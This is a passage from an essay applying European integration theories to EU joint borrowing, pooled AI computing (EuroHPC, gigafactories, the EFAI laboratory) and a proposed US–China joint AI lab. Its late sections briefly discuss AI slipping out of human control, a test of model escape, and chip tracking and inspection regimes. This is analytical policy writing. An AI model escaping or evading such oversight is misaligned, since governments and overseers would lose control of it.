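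Some governments insisted that the fund was a one-off and limited its purpose, size and duration. Germany's constitutional court relied on such limits when it allowed German participation in December 2022. The Union took over no old debts and gained no general power to tax, although Olaf Scholz, as German finance minister, had compared the fund with Alexander Hamilton's plan of 1790, under which the United States took over the debts of its states.

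Repaying the pandemic debt puts some pressure on governments to integrate further. The Commission's proposal for the 2028–2034 budget set aside about €168 billion for repayment. Unless the Union gets new revenue, governments will have to contribute more or cut other programmes. In 2020 they promised to look for new sources of revenue, but so far they have adopted only a contribution based on unrecycled plastic packaging. If they create substantial European taxes to repay the debt, that will be a good example of functional spillover.

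### Loans for weapons and for Ukraine

The Union first borrowed for its own members' rearmament in 2025, three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. That March the United States briefly suspended military aid to Ukraine, and the Commission proposed a loan scheme called Security Action for Europe (SAFE). The Council adopted it on 27 May, according to the European Commission's *SAFE* page. Countries can take up to 45 years to repay, and at least 65 per cent of the cost of most equipment has to come from suppliers in the Union, Ukraine or a few associated countries.

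| Borrowing | Maximum | How governments agreed | Who stayed out | Who repays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery fund, 2020 | €750 billion at 2018 prices | Unanimously, with ratification in every country | Nobody | The EU budget for grants, recipients for loans |
| SAFE, 2025 | €150 billion | By majority, under an emergency clause | Eight countries took no loans in the first round | Countries that borrow |
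| Ukraine loan, 2025 | €90 billion | All 27 allowed 24 to go ahead | Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia | Ukraine, if Russia pays reparations |

The European Parliament had no vote on SAFE under the emergency clause, and it challenged the decision in the Court of Justice. Austria, Germany, Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Slovenia and Sweden did not apply for loans in the first round. Germany had little reason to apply because it could borrow more cheaply by itself, although its budget contributions help guarantee the loans. Hungary abstained in the vote but later applied, and the approval of its loan in October completed the first round, according to Euronews' *Brussels approves Hungary’s €5.4bn defence loan* (2026).

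EU leaders first hoped to finance Ukraine with Russian central bank assets frozen in Europe, but Belgium, which holds most of them, feared having to bear the legal and financial risks. In December 2025 the leaders decided to borrow instead. The Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia let the others use the EU budget as security on condition that the three paid nothing. Since Ukraine has to repay only if it receives reparations, the other 24 may bear the cost. This joint borrowing weakens the claim that the recovery fund was a one-off, though a loan to Ukraine differs from grants among members.

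The Commission has paid out SAFE money more slowly than the threat might suggest. By the end of October 2026, it had paid almost €13.5 billion to 11 of the 19 participants (The Brussels Times, *EU’s €21.3b SAFE loans seek defence upgrades, co-operation with Ukraine*, 2026). France received its first €2.3 billion only on 4 December (European Commission, *France receives first €2.3 billion payment under SAFE defence instrument*, 2026).

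Some countries had asked for less than expected, which left €21.3 billion. The Commission encouraged governments to spend this on joint projects with Ukraine but could not force them to, as Euronews' *Brussels hopes its defence loans may help plug Ukraine’s budget hole* (2026) explains. Nine countries applied for €12.1 billion of it, including Slovenia, which had stayed out of the first round. They wanted about three-quarters of the money for their own forces, according to The Brussels Times' *Nine nations seek record defence funding in EU’s Security Action plan* (2026).

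By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on further joint debt. In October, Ukraine asked for at least €70 billion on top of the existing loan, according to Xinhua's *EU summit ends with mounting bills, unresolved divisions* (2026). At a summit in late November, leaders failed to agree on either a new €45 billion loan or the next seven-year budget. *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall* (Eyal, 2026) describes vetoes from Slovakia, Hungary and the Czech Republic, and a German demand that everyone share the burden.

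Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said the Union should take on no new debt and made his support for the budget depend on all 27 members helping to finance Ukraine (Zhu, Zhang and Zhang, *Special EU summit lays bare divisions over long-term budget, Ukraine funding*, 2026). In August, Germany and five other countries had already rejected further borrowing (The Irish Times, *Germany and ‘frugal’ allies signal budget compromise but reject further EU borrowing*, 2026). The Commission has proposed a standing power to borrow up to about €400 billion for loans in a future crisis, but this needs unanimous approval. Leaders planned to return to the budget on 17 and 18 December.

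The dispute shows a weakness in letting reluctant members stay out. Exemptions avoided three possible vetoes in 2025, but each one raises the cost for the other members, and Germany, which pays the most, is now unwilling to exempt the same three countries again.

### Why money, borders and armies are hard to share

The German political scientists Philipp Genschel and Markus Jachtenfuchs think that disputes over money, borders and armies follow a common pattern because all three involve core state powers. Their *Bellicist Integration* defines these powers as coercive force, money and administration, the resources a government needs to act.

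The Union can regulate how members use such powers, for example by limiting their deficits, or it can build its own capacities, such as a tax or a border force. These capacities would help it solve common problems, but governments and voters fear that it might misuse them, so they attach strict controls that make the capacities less useful. Frontex, for example, can have thousands of officers but cannot send them to a country that refuses them. Under SAFE, the Commission raises the money, but national governments choose the weapons and command the troops.

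This theory combines the older ones. The prospect of joint gains explains why governments want common capacities, and their concern for sovereignty explains why they limit those capacities with controls. The theory explains better than Hoffmann's idea of high politics why governments so often agree on something that works badly, since Hoffmann expected them to refuse.

Jachtenfuchs and Genschel (2018), in *From market integration to core state powers*, drew a gloomier conclusion from the euro and refugee crises. They argued that governments could not share risks and burdens centrally, that tighter rules did not work, and that it was unattractive for some countries to integrate without the rest. Governments therefore had to shift the burden onto outsiders, as they did in the agreement with Turkey. The recovery fund contradicted the first claim two years later, but the quarrel over who should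 pay for Ukraine suggests that they were at least partly right about the difficulty of integrating without every country.

### Does war build a European state?

If governments normally keep these powers, they may give them up only when something unusual happens. Kelemen and McNamara (2017), in *How Theories of State-building Explain the EU*, think that a military threat can lead them to do so. Historically, rulers built central states for security and to gain from larger markets. A common market requires shared laws and courts. To fight wars, states also need soldiers, taxes to pay them and officials to collect the taxes, and people accept these more readily when they fear an enemy. Kelemen and McNamara argue that states developed most completely where both pressures were present.

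One view is that the Union has powerful courts but little money and no army because it has developed mainly under pressure from markets. Its budget is only 1 to 1.2 per cent of national income, according to Naharnet's *Ukraine loan is in limbo after EU budget talks stall* (2026). The founders of the euro had no war to pay for, so they felt little need for a common treasury. The Schengen countries opened their internal borders for economic reasons and did not build a common force to guard their external border.

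This theory explains the Union's uneven development well, but it does not easily explain the 1950s. Western Europe faced a serious Soviet threat when the French Assembly rejected the Defence Community. NATO gave the six governments another way to protect themselves, so the theory seems to apply only to threats that existing alliances cannot handle.

McNamara and Kelemen (2021) published a revised version of the argument in *State-building and the European Union*, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine tested it. Genschel (2022), in *Bellicist integration?*, found that the Union centralised almost no core state powers in the first months of the war and instead helped its members strengthen their own. He argues that a military threat can also prevent centralisation. This seems plausible, because a government that may need to fight soon will usually expand its own army before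 trying to merge it with others.

SAFE came after Genschel's article, but it mostly follows the pattern he described. In March 2025 the Commission said its rearmament plan could mobilise about €800 billion. Only €150 billion of this was common borrowing, and the rest was national spending that looser budget rules would allow. The same month, Germany changed its constitution to allow itself to borrow much more for its own defence. Each country still decides whether to send its soldiers to war.

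The pandemic is an even bigger problem for Kelemen and McNamara's theory. Governments faced no military threat, yet they borrowed five times as much as they did for SAFE and distributed over half of it as grants. If a pandemic counts as equivalent to a war, almost any severe crisis would support the theory. Schimmelfennig and Freudlsperger, in *What drives contemporary European polity formation?*, tested the theory on 48 policy areas over 45 years. They found that the Union had mainly gained powers to correct the shortcomings of its earlier market rules, and that its development was less lopsided than the theory suggests. Security crises had led the Union to close its outer borders more firmly, but not to take over control of them.

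Kelemen and McNamara warned against judging state-building by a few years' events. They could answer that rulers often borrowed for wars long before they built modern armies and tax systems, and SAFE's borrowing might be a similar early step. But SAFE also funds national forces, which could make governments less willing to merge them later. An American withdrawal from NATO would be a better test than the war so far, because European governments would lose the protection that has let them keep separate armies since 1954.

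## Europe's pooled AI computing and research

Training an advanced AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, which is more than most European universities, firms or governments can afford alone. European governments have shared supercomputers since 2018, and in December 2026 seven of them announced a shared AI laboratory. Like Euratom, these projects pool an expensive technology in which the United States is ahead. Because the projects are new, supporters of each theory can make predictions before they know the outcome, which was seldom possible with the older cases.

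### From research machines to gigafactories

A partnership called the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) buys the shared machines. The Commission called for European supercomputers in 2016, and seven governments signed a declaration supporting the idea in Rome in March 2017. The Commission then proposed a regulation, which the Council adopted in 2018. EuroHPC started with about €1 billion of public money, roughly half of it from the EU budget, and bought machines mainly for scientific work such as climate modelling. In 2021 ministers renewed it with a budget of about €7 billion through 2027. All 27 EU members now take part, as do several neighbouring countries.

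The founding regulation gave the Commission half the votes on EuroHPC's governing board, so nothing could pass without it. When the board voted on buying a large machine, each government's share of the other half depended on how much it was paying. EuroHPC typically covers up to half the cost of such a machine and allocates a matching share of its computing time to users across Europe. The governments that pay the rest allocate the remaining time, and a national centre houses and runs the machine. In a recent example, EuroHPC and six countries are paying for LUMI-AI, which the French state-owned firm Bull will build in Finland with American chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*).

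EuroHPC's role first expanded after the success of ChatGPT. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen announced that European start-ups would be able to train AI models on its shared supercomputers. The Commission proposed the necessary change in January 2024, and ministers adopted it that summer. The change allowed EuroHPC to support AI Factories, which combine a supercomputer suited to AI with data, training and advice for firms.

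The second expansion was much larger. In Paris in February 2025, von der Leyen announced plans for four AI gigafactories and called the partnership behind them "akin to a CERN for AI", EUbusiness reported. Acting on a Commission proposal, ministers adopted Regulation 2026/150, which let EuroHPC support the gigafactories. Bidding for seven opened in July 2026. According to McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, each should have at least 100,000 advanced chips, which would make it about four times as powerful as the data centres now running in the Union.

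| Stage | Who proposed it | Who pays | What stayed national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research supercomputers, 2018 | The Commission, after seven governments declared their support | The Union and participating governments, about half each | Host centres, and computing time that national money bought |
| AI Factories, 2024 | The Commission | The Union and participating governments | The same, and each government's decision whether to bid |
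| AI Gigafactories, 2026 | The Commission | Private investors about two-thirds, the Union and governments the rest | Building permits, electricity supply and the decision to contribute |

The Commission made all three proposals, but this is weak evidence for neofunctionalism because its near-monopoly on proposing laws means it would have made them whoever had the idea. Von der Leyen's announcements are somewhat better evidence, because she made them before governments had agreed to anything. But governments showed little reluctance. When the Commission asked in 2025 who might want to build a gigafactory, it received 76 replies, covering sites in 16 countries. Any official who offered to help pay for data centres would probably have attracted interest.

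It is also unclear how much money there is. McNeil reports €10 billion in public funding, which the Commission hopes will attract €20 billion from private investors. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, puts the amount committed at about €1 billion. Both figures can be right if the larger one includes money that governments have yet to find. The regulation caps the Union's share at 17 per cent of a gigafactory's capital cost and requires the governments involved to at least match it. If the Union paid the maximum and governments matched it exactly, public funding would cover about €10 billion of a €30 billion total. Some of that may depend on the unsettled budget for 2028–2034. Warso and Keseru's (2026) study of EU spending on AI, *From Frameworks to Factories*, has separate parts on the problems of analysing the public and the private figures.

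Private promises are even vaguer. When von der Leyen launched the wider investment plan in 2025, the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of about 70 companies led by an American venture capital firm, pledged €150 billion. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked the group and EU officials for details and got almost none.

### A laboratory for seven countries

Governments were more visible in starting the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the Commission in Paris on 2 December 2026. The Élysée's press release, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes a non-profit laboratory that will publish its science openly. The laboratory is meant for research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs more computing and engineering than a university can provide. Telecompaper's *EU countries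 team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

EFAI will begin with more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns Lidl, have committed €800 million over five years. The participating countries plan to add 100 million hours of chip time a year on public computers. This is equivalent to running about 11,400 chips continuously, or roughly a ninth of the chips in one gigafactory.

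The press release gives no monetary value for this computing time. If an hour were worth €2, the governments would be contributing €200 million a year, or €1 billion over five years, which is more than the private partners have promised. But governments can take back computing time more easily than cash paid into a common fund, because they can reassign time on their own machines when a national project needs it. In Moravcsik's terms, they have so far done little to make their promise credible.

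EFAI's planned legal form gives the Commission less control than it has in EuroHPC. The laboratory is to be a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a type of body the Union created in 2022 for projects run jointly by at least three member states. The Commission approves the consortium's statutes and attends its assembly, but it has no vote there and can veto only activities that certain EU programmes fund. Other member states may join later on fair terms. The statutes will settle how the members divide their votes and how much influence the companies get. The form does not by itself imply any great political ambition, since eight governments have used it to share digital services for schools, according to the European Commission's *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium launches today to strengthen digital sovereignty in education*.

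Supporters of new intergovernmentalism would expect this choice, since it creates a new specialised body and leaves the Commission in a supporting role. But the small number of founders is weaker evidence than it seems, because EuroHPC also began with seven governments, including five of these founders, and included every member state within a few years.

An industrial project that began in September is even more clearly intergovernmental. Krempl (2026), in *Europe's billion-euro offensive*, reports that 19 countries intend to direct more than €10 billion into industrial AI through a procedure for "important projects of common European interest", which lets each government subsidise firms in its own country beyond the usual limits. The governments coordinate their spending but don't put it into a common fund. The Commission has to approve the subsidies, but it has had this power since the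 Treaty of Rome.

### What became of the "CERN for AI"

CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for proposals to pool AI research. Twelve European states founded it by treaty in the 1950s. Its members pay in proportion to national income, have one vote each on its council, and share machines that none of them would have built alone.

*Building CERN for AI*, a paper by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), proposes giving leading researchers first-rate resources and considerable autonomy, and directing them at one problem, how to build AI systems that people can trust. CFG later made a similar case about RAISE, a Commission programme for AI in science, arguing that Europe could counter fragmentation by concentrating resources on trustworthy general-purpose models.

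EFAI keeps several of these ideas. It is non-profit, pools computing and expertise, and is supposed to work on problems that commercial laboratories neglect. In an assessment of an earlier plan for a Frontier AI Initiative, CFG argued that a non-profit structure would protect researchers from commercial pressure to "release or perish". That plan expected private investors to take over successful projects, and EFAI also hopes to produce start-ups.

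The governments dropped the parts that would have bound them most. EFAI has no treaty of its own and no permanent national dues, and it will rely on public computers shared with other users. Its starting fund is about what CERN spends in a year. Its stated purposes are broader than the think tank's single mission and include competitiveness, technological sovereignty and keeping talented people in Europe. A broad purpose makes it easier for seven governments to agree, because each can expect something different from the laboratory, but it leaves them more to argue about when they choose what to fund.

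Even a full copy of CERN might not have led to further integration. CERN has more than doubled its membership and built a series of larger machines, but it has never gained authority over its members' energy, industrial or education policies. Its members could give physicists the common accelerator they needed without changing much else.

### More money or more authority

Neofunctionalists can make a reasonable case from EuroHPC's history. Governments set it up for scientific computing, but it later began helping start-ups and then supporting huge commercial data centres. Firms have also begun to compete for what it offers. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Digitale Souveränität* names Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits among those seeking a gigafactory, and Schwarz Digits is also a founding partner of EFAI. Companies with this much at stake will presumably lobby for the next round of funding.

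The neofunctionalist account is weakest in explaining why EuroHPC's role grew, because the cause of each expansion does not look like functional spillover. Scientists could have kept using the shared supercomputers whether or not start-ups had access, and AI Factories did not make gigafactories necessary. Governments acted because American and Chinese companies were pulling ahead. Foreign competition had similarly prompted the single market programme. EuroHPC helped because it already had staff, rules and experience of buying computers, so governments did not need to negotiate a new body.

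Intergovernmentalists can explain the distribution of machines more easily. The Union's computing power now comes from 19 sites between Finland and Spain. A few big sites would make more sense if the only aim were to train the largest possible models, but governments that help to pay usually want something built at home. National hosting also has the practical advantage that no single electricity grid has to carry the whole load. The choice of the seven gigafactory sites should help to separate these motives. If the winners are in countries with cheap power and good connections, efficiency probably decided the choice. A distribution that follows national contributions or political weight would suggest that governments bargained over the sites.

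EuroHPC's growth since 2018 has mostly been in its budget. A larger budget for the same task is not integration, because governments can spend ten times as much on shared machines and still decide everything else for themselves. EuroHPC has also gained new tasks, which widens the scope of common action a little. Governments gave up most of the authority they have ceded at the start, when they accepted a board in which the Commission has half the votes and a rule that host countries cannot take over EuroHPC's computing time. EuroHPC cannot make an unwilling government host a machine, pay for one, supply it with electricity or close a competing national centre. It has nothing like the High Authority's powers over steel firms. Schmitter's concept of spill-around, in which tasks increase without more authority, describes EuroHPC better than spillover does.

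More users can also gain access without any transfer of authority. Loupia (2026), in *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*, reports that Canada has obtained access to the EU-funded supercomputers for its researchers and start-ups. Canada did not have to join the Union or adopt its laws.

Governments have given the Commission real authority over AI through the AI Act of 2024, rather than through the computing projects. The Act lets the Commission supervise and fine the makers of general-purpose models. Its legal basis is the single market, where different national rules would have created new barriers to trade. This transfer is much closer to functional spillover than anything in the computing projects, and it happened before the gigafactories or EFAI existed.

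### Rules that the projects might require

The evidence for spillover would be stronger if governments adopted a common rule because a pooled project could not work properly without it. The rule would have to bind governments that would have preferred to decide for themselves, and there should be signs that they would not have adopted it without the project. Otherwise almost any new EU technology law could count as evidence for neofunctionalism.

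Such a rule is most likely to emerge in energy. If each chip, with its cooling and supporting equipment, uses 1.5 kilowatts, a gigafactory with 100,000 chips needs 150 megawatts day and night, or about 1.3 million megawatt-hours a year. If electricity costs €50 more per megawatt-hour in one host country than in another, a site there pays about €66 million more a year. Its government will be tempted to subsidise the power, and others may follow. The Coal and Steel Community had a similar problem with railway freight rates. A binding agreement on electricity prices for shared data centres would support Haas's account. But governments tolerated the freight rate problem for years, and they may well tolerate unequal power prices too.

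The gigafactories will depend on American chips, which could create a different kind of pressure. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced limits on exports of AI chips that would have applied to 17 EU members, including Poland and Luxembourg, while exempting the other ten. The Trump administration withdrew the rule before firms had to comply with it. If a similar rule returned, some of EFAI's members could be allowed to buy far more computing power than others. They might respond by buying chips together and transferring authority over their distribution to a common body. Each might also negotiate with Washington on its own, as intergovernmentalists would expect.

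Dependence on foreign technology will not necessarily push European governments together. They have lived with dependence on American suppliers before, including in nuclear fuel. Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) presents EFAI as an attempt to stop relying on American and Chinese technology, yet one of its two named private partners is American. Tarkowski and Sieker, in *Public AI Policy Brief*, warn that without a clear idea of what it wants from AI, Europe could spend billions and become more dependent.

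Security clearance and access to models matter only if the laboratory produces something that its members do not want to publish. As long as EFAI keeps to open science, a researcher from any member country can work there without handling secrets, and nobody has to decide which governments may use the results. This openness removes one of the main ways a shared laboratory could lead to shared security policy. That would change if, for example, EFAI developed a model that was good at finding software vulnerabilities. The seven governments would then need to agree on who could use it and whose background checks to trust. They could create a common clearance system and let a majority decide on access, or they could end the joint work and continue it separately at home.

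## Whether a joint AI project between rival powers would grow into a wider union

The seven governments behind the European Future AI Initiative already belong to the European Union, apply the same market rules and answer to the same court. The United States and China have no such shared institutions or rules, and each treats the other as its main rival in AI. Some writers have nevertheless proposed that the two countries jointly build or restrict advanced AI. Haas and Moravcsik developed their theories for Western Europe, so using them to predict what such a project would become means applying them to very different conditions.

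### Proposals to share AI and to restrict it

Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that a race for AI supremacy endangers even the leader, because a rival that expects to lose may attack first. They think disarmament would fail, since countries that gave up advanced AI would also lose its civilian benefits. A country would lose almost nothing by sharing a model, because it would keep its own copy. But a government that promised to share its best model could secretly build a better one and hand over an inferior one.

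Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory that would stay ahead of every other. It would merge the staff, knowledge and intellectual property of two leading companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and both governments would channel their AI investment into it. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. Each country would also get roughly half of the computing power used to run models rather than train them. Goldstein and Salib do not say who would direct the laboratory or how the governments would settle disagreements.

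*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a joint project for "bridge powers", countries with good researchers and some computing power but too little to keep up alone. In 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. The blueprint forecasts that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion by 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025. Members would pool computing, researchers and data at a few core sites. Governments would oversee the project, but appointed managers would run it. The founders would decide later whether to license the models or release them openly.

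A third proposal would have governments stop building more powerful AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and check how their owners use them. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the two powers, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections.

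The ban would transfer the most authority, even though it would involve the least sharing. A government that joined a research project could still use its other computers as it liked, but under the ban it would need permission to train even a fairly large model on its own territory at its own expense.

### US–China talks in December 2026

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that they decided on an official AI dialogue after a summit in Beijing in May 2026 and had held the first round by late September. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, they announced a channel to communicate about AI incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the stated purpose of the dialogue is "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and another exchange is due by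 November.

Xi and Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump also told reporters that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, had expected little because the two countries distrust each other, and was still disappointed.

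None of this pools resources or gives a common body any authority. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) thinks binding agreements are probably impossible for now and recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer out of self-interest and the two exchange testing methods and warnings. Chinese companies have begun to do more on their own. Thorbecke cites an analysis that found published safety reports for only 3.6 per cent of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report with outside evaluations, and DeepSeek has commissioned an outside test of whether one of its models could escape human control.

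Sheehan also warns against letting China trade safety measures for looser export controls on chips, because he doubts that a government would do safety work properly if it were a concession. He may be right, but the six European governments reached many of their bargains by linking unrelated issues.

### What the joint laboratory would force governments to decide

Goldstein and Salib do not discuss integration theory, but the joint laboratory they describe is a good case to apply it to. Functional spillover requires a goal that governments can't secure without further steps. Here the goal is that neither country falls behind in AI.

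Rival laboratories would create the most pressure to extend the agreement. The plan works only while nobody in either country has a better model, but the two merged companies would still have competitors, and either government could start a secret project. If one of these rivals overtook the joint laboratory, access to the joint model would no longer reassure anyone. The governments would then have to inspect or limit AI development throughout both countries, using much of the chip tracking that Scher and colleagues propose. Governments tolerated unequal freight rates in the common coal market for years, but they would find a rival's secret AI project harder to accept, and would probably either extend the agreement or abandon it.

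Chips would be the next problem. By the blueprint's figures for October 2025, the United States has computing power equal to about 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and China about 231,000. Equalising the two by transfer would mean moving the equivalent of 424,000 H100s to China, or 39 per cent of the American total. These figures include computing for training, so they are only a rough guide to a split of inference computing. The alternative is to let China buy many more advanced chips. Bessent said in Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that the best chip China could buy under licence was the H200, from Nvidia's second tier. An equal split would therefore require a common policy on chip exports and someone to count the chips. Splitting only the laboratory's own computers would be much easier, but it would preserve most of the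 American advantage.

The project's need for electricity would create less pressure for a wider union than its need for security, because each country can build its own power stations. Staff from both countries would know how the model worked, and a theft at either site would expose it, so each government would want some say over whom the other hired. But the governments could limit any shared hiring rules to the laboratory.

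Military use might end the project. If both armed forces relied on versions of the same base model, each would know a good deal about the other's weaknesses. Each would have a strong reason to build a separate military model, which would restart the competition the laboratory was meant to end. Exempting military work, as Euratom did for France, would therefore be much more damaging here than it was in Euratom. A common policy on military AI would solve the problem, but Hoffmann would expect both governments to refuse one.

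Even with equal access to a model, a country with more capital, or with companies that adapted faster, would gain more from it. Honduras restored tariffs on its neighbours' goods because of unequal gains, and a similar quarrel would be no less likely over AI.

### Haas and Schmitter's conditions

Haas and Schmitter listed nine conditions in 1964, six of which can be judged before a union starts work. Most of those six do not hold between the United States and China.

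| Condition | United States and China |
|---|---|
| Similar size and power | Mostly met, though the United States has far more computing power |
| Existing trade and contact | Partly met, since trade is large but the United States restricts the most relevant technology |
| Freely organised interest groups | Met in the United States but not in China |
| Compatible aims among elites | Mostly not met, apart from some shared fear of losing control of AI |
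| Governments' aims for the union | To avoid being dominated by the other, with no wish for political unity |
| Powers of the common institutions | Not specified in the proposal |

The Chinese and American governments share a fear of losing control of AI. A Chinese policy framework issued in September added the loss of human control to its list of risks, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese company Zhipu, has said that AI capable of improving itself will require international cooperation. But the two governments still compete for supremacy in the same technology. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists Taiwan and technology competition among the questions that their September meeting left unresolved.

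Political spillover would also be lopsided. In the United States, chipmakers that wanted Chinese customers and researchers who worked at the laboratory could lobby for the project, while AI companies that had lost government money to it would lobby against it. Chinese executives can speak in public, as Tang did, but they can't organise against the Communist Party's policy. The American government might therefore face domestic pressure to stay in the project, while China's leaders could leave with much less resistance. That would give American officials a reason to avoid creating a lobby for the project.

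### The terms each side could get

Liberal intergovernmentalists would begin with what each country could do alone. Suppose a joint laboratory would produce 100 units of benefit, while working separately would give the United States 50 and China 20. In the Nash bargaining model, the two governments share the extra 30 units equally, so the United States gets 65 and China gets 35. Goldstein and Salib's equal split would give the United States only 50, no more than it would get alone. Bessent's position fits this reasoning, since he considers the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

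Goldstein and Salib would answer that 50 is far too high, because a race could end in war or in the loss of control over AI. If competing separately were worth only 10 to each country, the model would predict an equal split of 50 each. Their proposal therefore depends on persuading the leading country that its lead is worth very little. Better evidence that advanced AI is uncontrollable would help persuade it, but another year of a comfortable lead would make this harder.

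The laboratory would also change the bargain over time. Chinese and American engineers would learn from each other, but the country that was behind would probably learn more. If this raised what China could achieve alone from 20 to 40, a renegotiation would leave the United States with 55 instead of 65. An American government that foresaw this would demand compensation at the start or refuse to merge the staff. China also has a reason to wait, because developing its own chips successfully would improve its terms. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to develop their own chips, although he thinks they are many years behind.

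Both sides would also fear cheating. In a dispute over subsidies, a penalty can deter cheating because a government that cheats has to keep dealing with its partners, but one that secretly gained a decisive military advantage might never face the penalty. Inspectors would have to find a secret project before it succeeded, and they might have only months. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that during an American pause, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

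Moravcsik would expect the governments to delegate only what this problem required. They might let a common body inspect data centres, count chips and cut off a government that broke the rules. That would be unusually intrusive for both countries, but it would not require common taxes, a common trade policy or a court that citizens could use. Even the inspections might stay partly national, since Scher and colleagues also want each power to verify compliance independently.

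The two governments would also find it hard to pool authority as member states do in the Council of the EU, where a majority can bind a government that voted against a decision. Two governments with equal votes can act only when both agree. They could give a casting vote to the laboratory's director or a neutral outsider, but each would fear that this person favoured the other. The bridge powers would avoid this difficulty because they would have enough members to outvote one.

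### Could the laboratory escape its sponsors?

The laboratory's staff would know much more about its models than officials in Washington or Beijing, and control gaps usually start with this kind of difference in knowledge. Disagreement between the sponsors would give the staff more freedom. Suppose that the American government wants the laboratory to spend 20 per cent of its computing on safety research and the Chinese government wants 40 per cent. If both governments must agree to change the figure, the director can choose anything between 20 and 40, because any change would displease one of them and that government could block it.

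Either government could still stop the work, though, by cutting off the money, detaining its own citizens or switching off the computers on its territory. The laboratory would have no equivalent of the national judges who enforce the Court of Justice's rulings. Pierson's other sources of control gaps would matter less than in Europe, because a new president or party leader who disliked the arrangement could leave it without unanimous consent.

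AI could create a worse gap in the governments' control. If models did most of the research, even the laboratory's directors might not understand what was happening. Goldstein and Salib accept that people may be unable to keep powerful AI aligned with human goals, but expect a joint laboratory to be more careful than two competing ones. If the joint laboratory failed, the governments would lose control to AI rather than to a common institution, a possibility neither Pierson nor Haas had in mind.

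Leaving would be easy at first because a government could take a copy of the model with it. In this respect the laboratory would resemble Schengen more than the euro. A government would be most tempted to leave just after a breakthrough. The sponsors could make leaving harder by keeping the model on computers that neither controlled alone, but then neither could be sure of access to it in a crisis. Otherwise, leaving would become harder only slowly, as companies in both countries came to depend on the laboratory's updates. Rapid progress might speed this up, since a country that left would soon have an outdated model unless it could develop the next one itself.

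### How far the European comparison holds

The Coal and Steel Community is the most encouraging precedent, because France and Germany had fought three wars in seventy years and were sharing the coal and steel they needed to wage war. But West Germany was a defeated country that wanted equal status. The United States also kept troops in Europe and protected the members against both the Soviet Union and a German revival, so France could take risks it might otherwise have refused. No third country could protect the United States and China from each other.

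The six founding members were also democracies in which unions, firms and parties could organise across borders. A Chinese researcher might come to value the joint laboratory as much as German union leaders came to value the Community, but could not pressure the Chinese government.

The Soviet threat gave Western European governments a common enemy, while the United States and China are each other's main military concern. Goldstein and Salib suggest that uncontrollable AI could give the two countries a common enemy too. They recall that in 1985 Reagan asked Gorbachev whether their countries would cooperate against an alien invasion, and Gorbachev said they would. This is a fair argument for cooperation but a weak one for merger, since the European Defence Community failed despite the Soviet threat.

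Time may be the largest difference. The union leaders Kriesberg studied had about five years to change their minds, and the six member states took seventeen years to move from the coal and steel treaty to a customs union. Scher and colleagues cite median forecasts between 2028 and 2033 for AI that automates AI research, and several forecasters have since moved their dates earlier. Even a laboratory founded in 2027 might have only a year or two before its models transformed the bargain it rested on. Governments can sign an agreement that quickly, but interest groups and habits of cooperation take longer to develop.

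The bridge-power project is much closer to the European case. If its members were mainly the democracies of Europe, Canada and Japan, they would have free interest groups, American protection and a shared fear of depending on foreign models. Abecassis and colleagues want the project to avoid computers owned by foreign companies, which could lead members to buy chips and build data centres together. But two of the blueprint's precedents, CERN and Airbus, operated for decades without drawing their members into a closer political union.

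### The case that AI makes merger more likely

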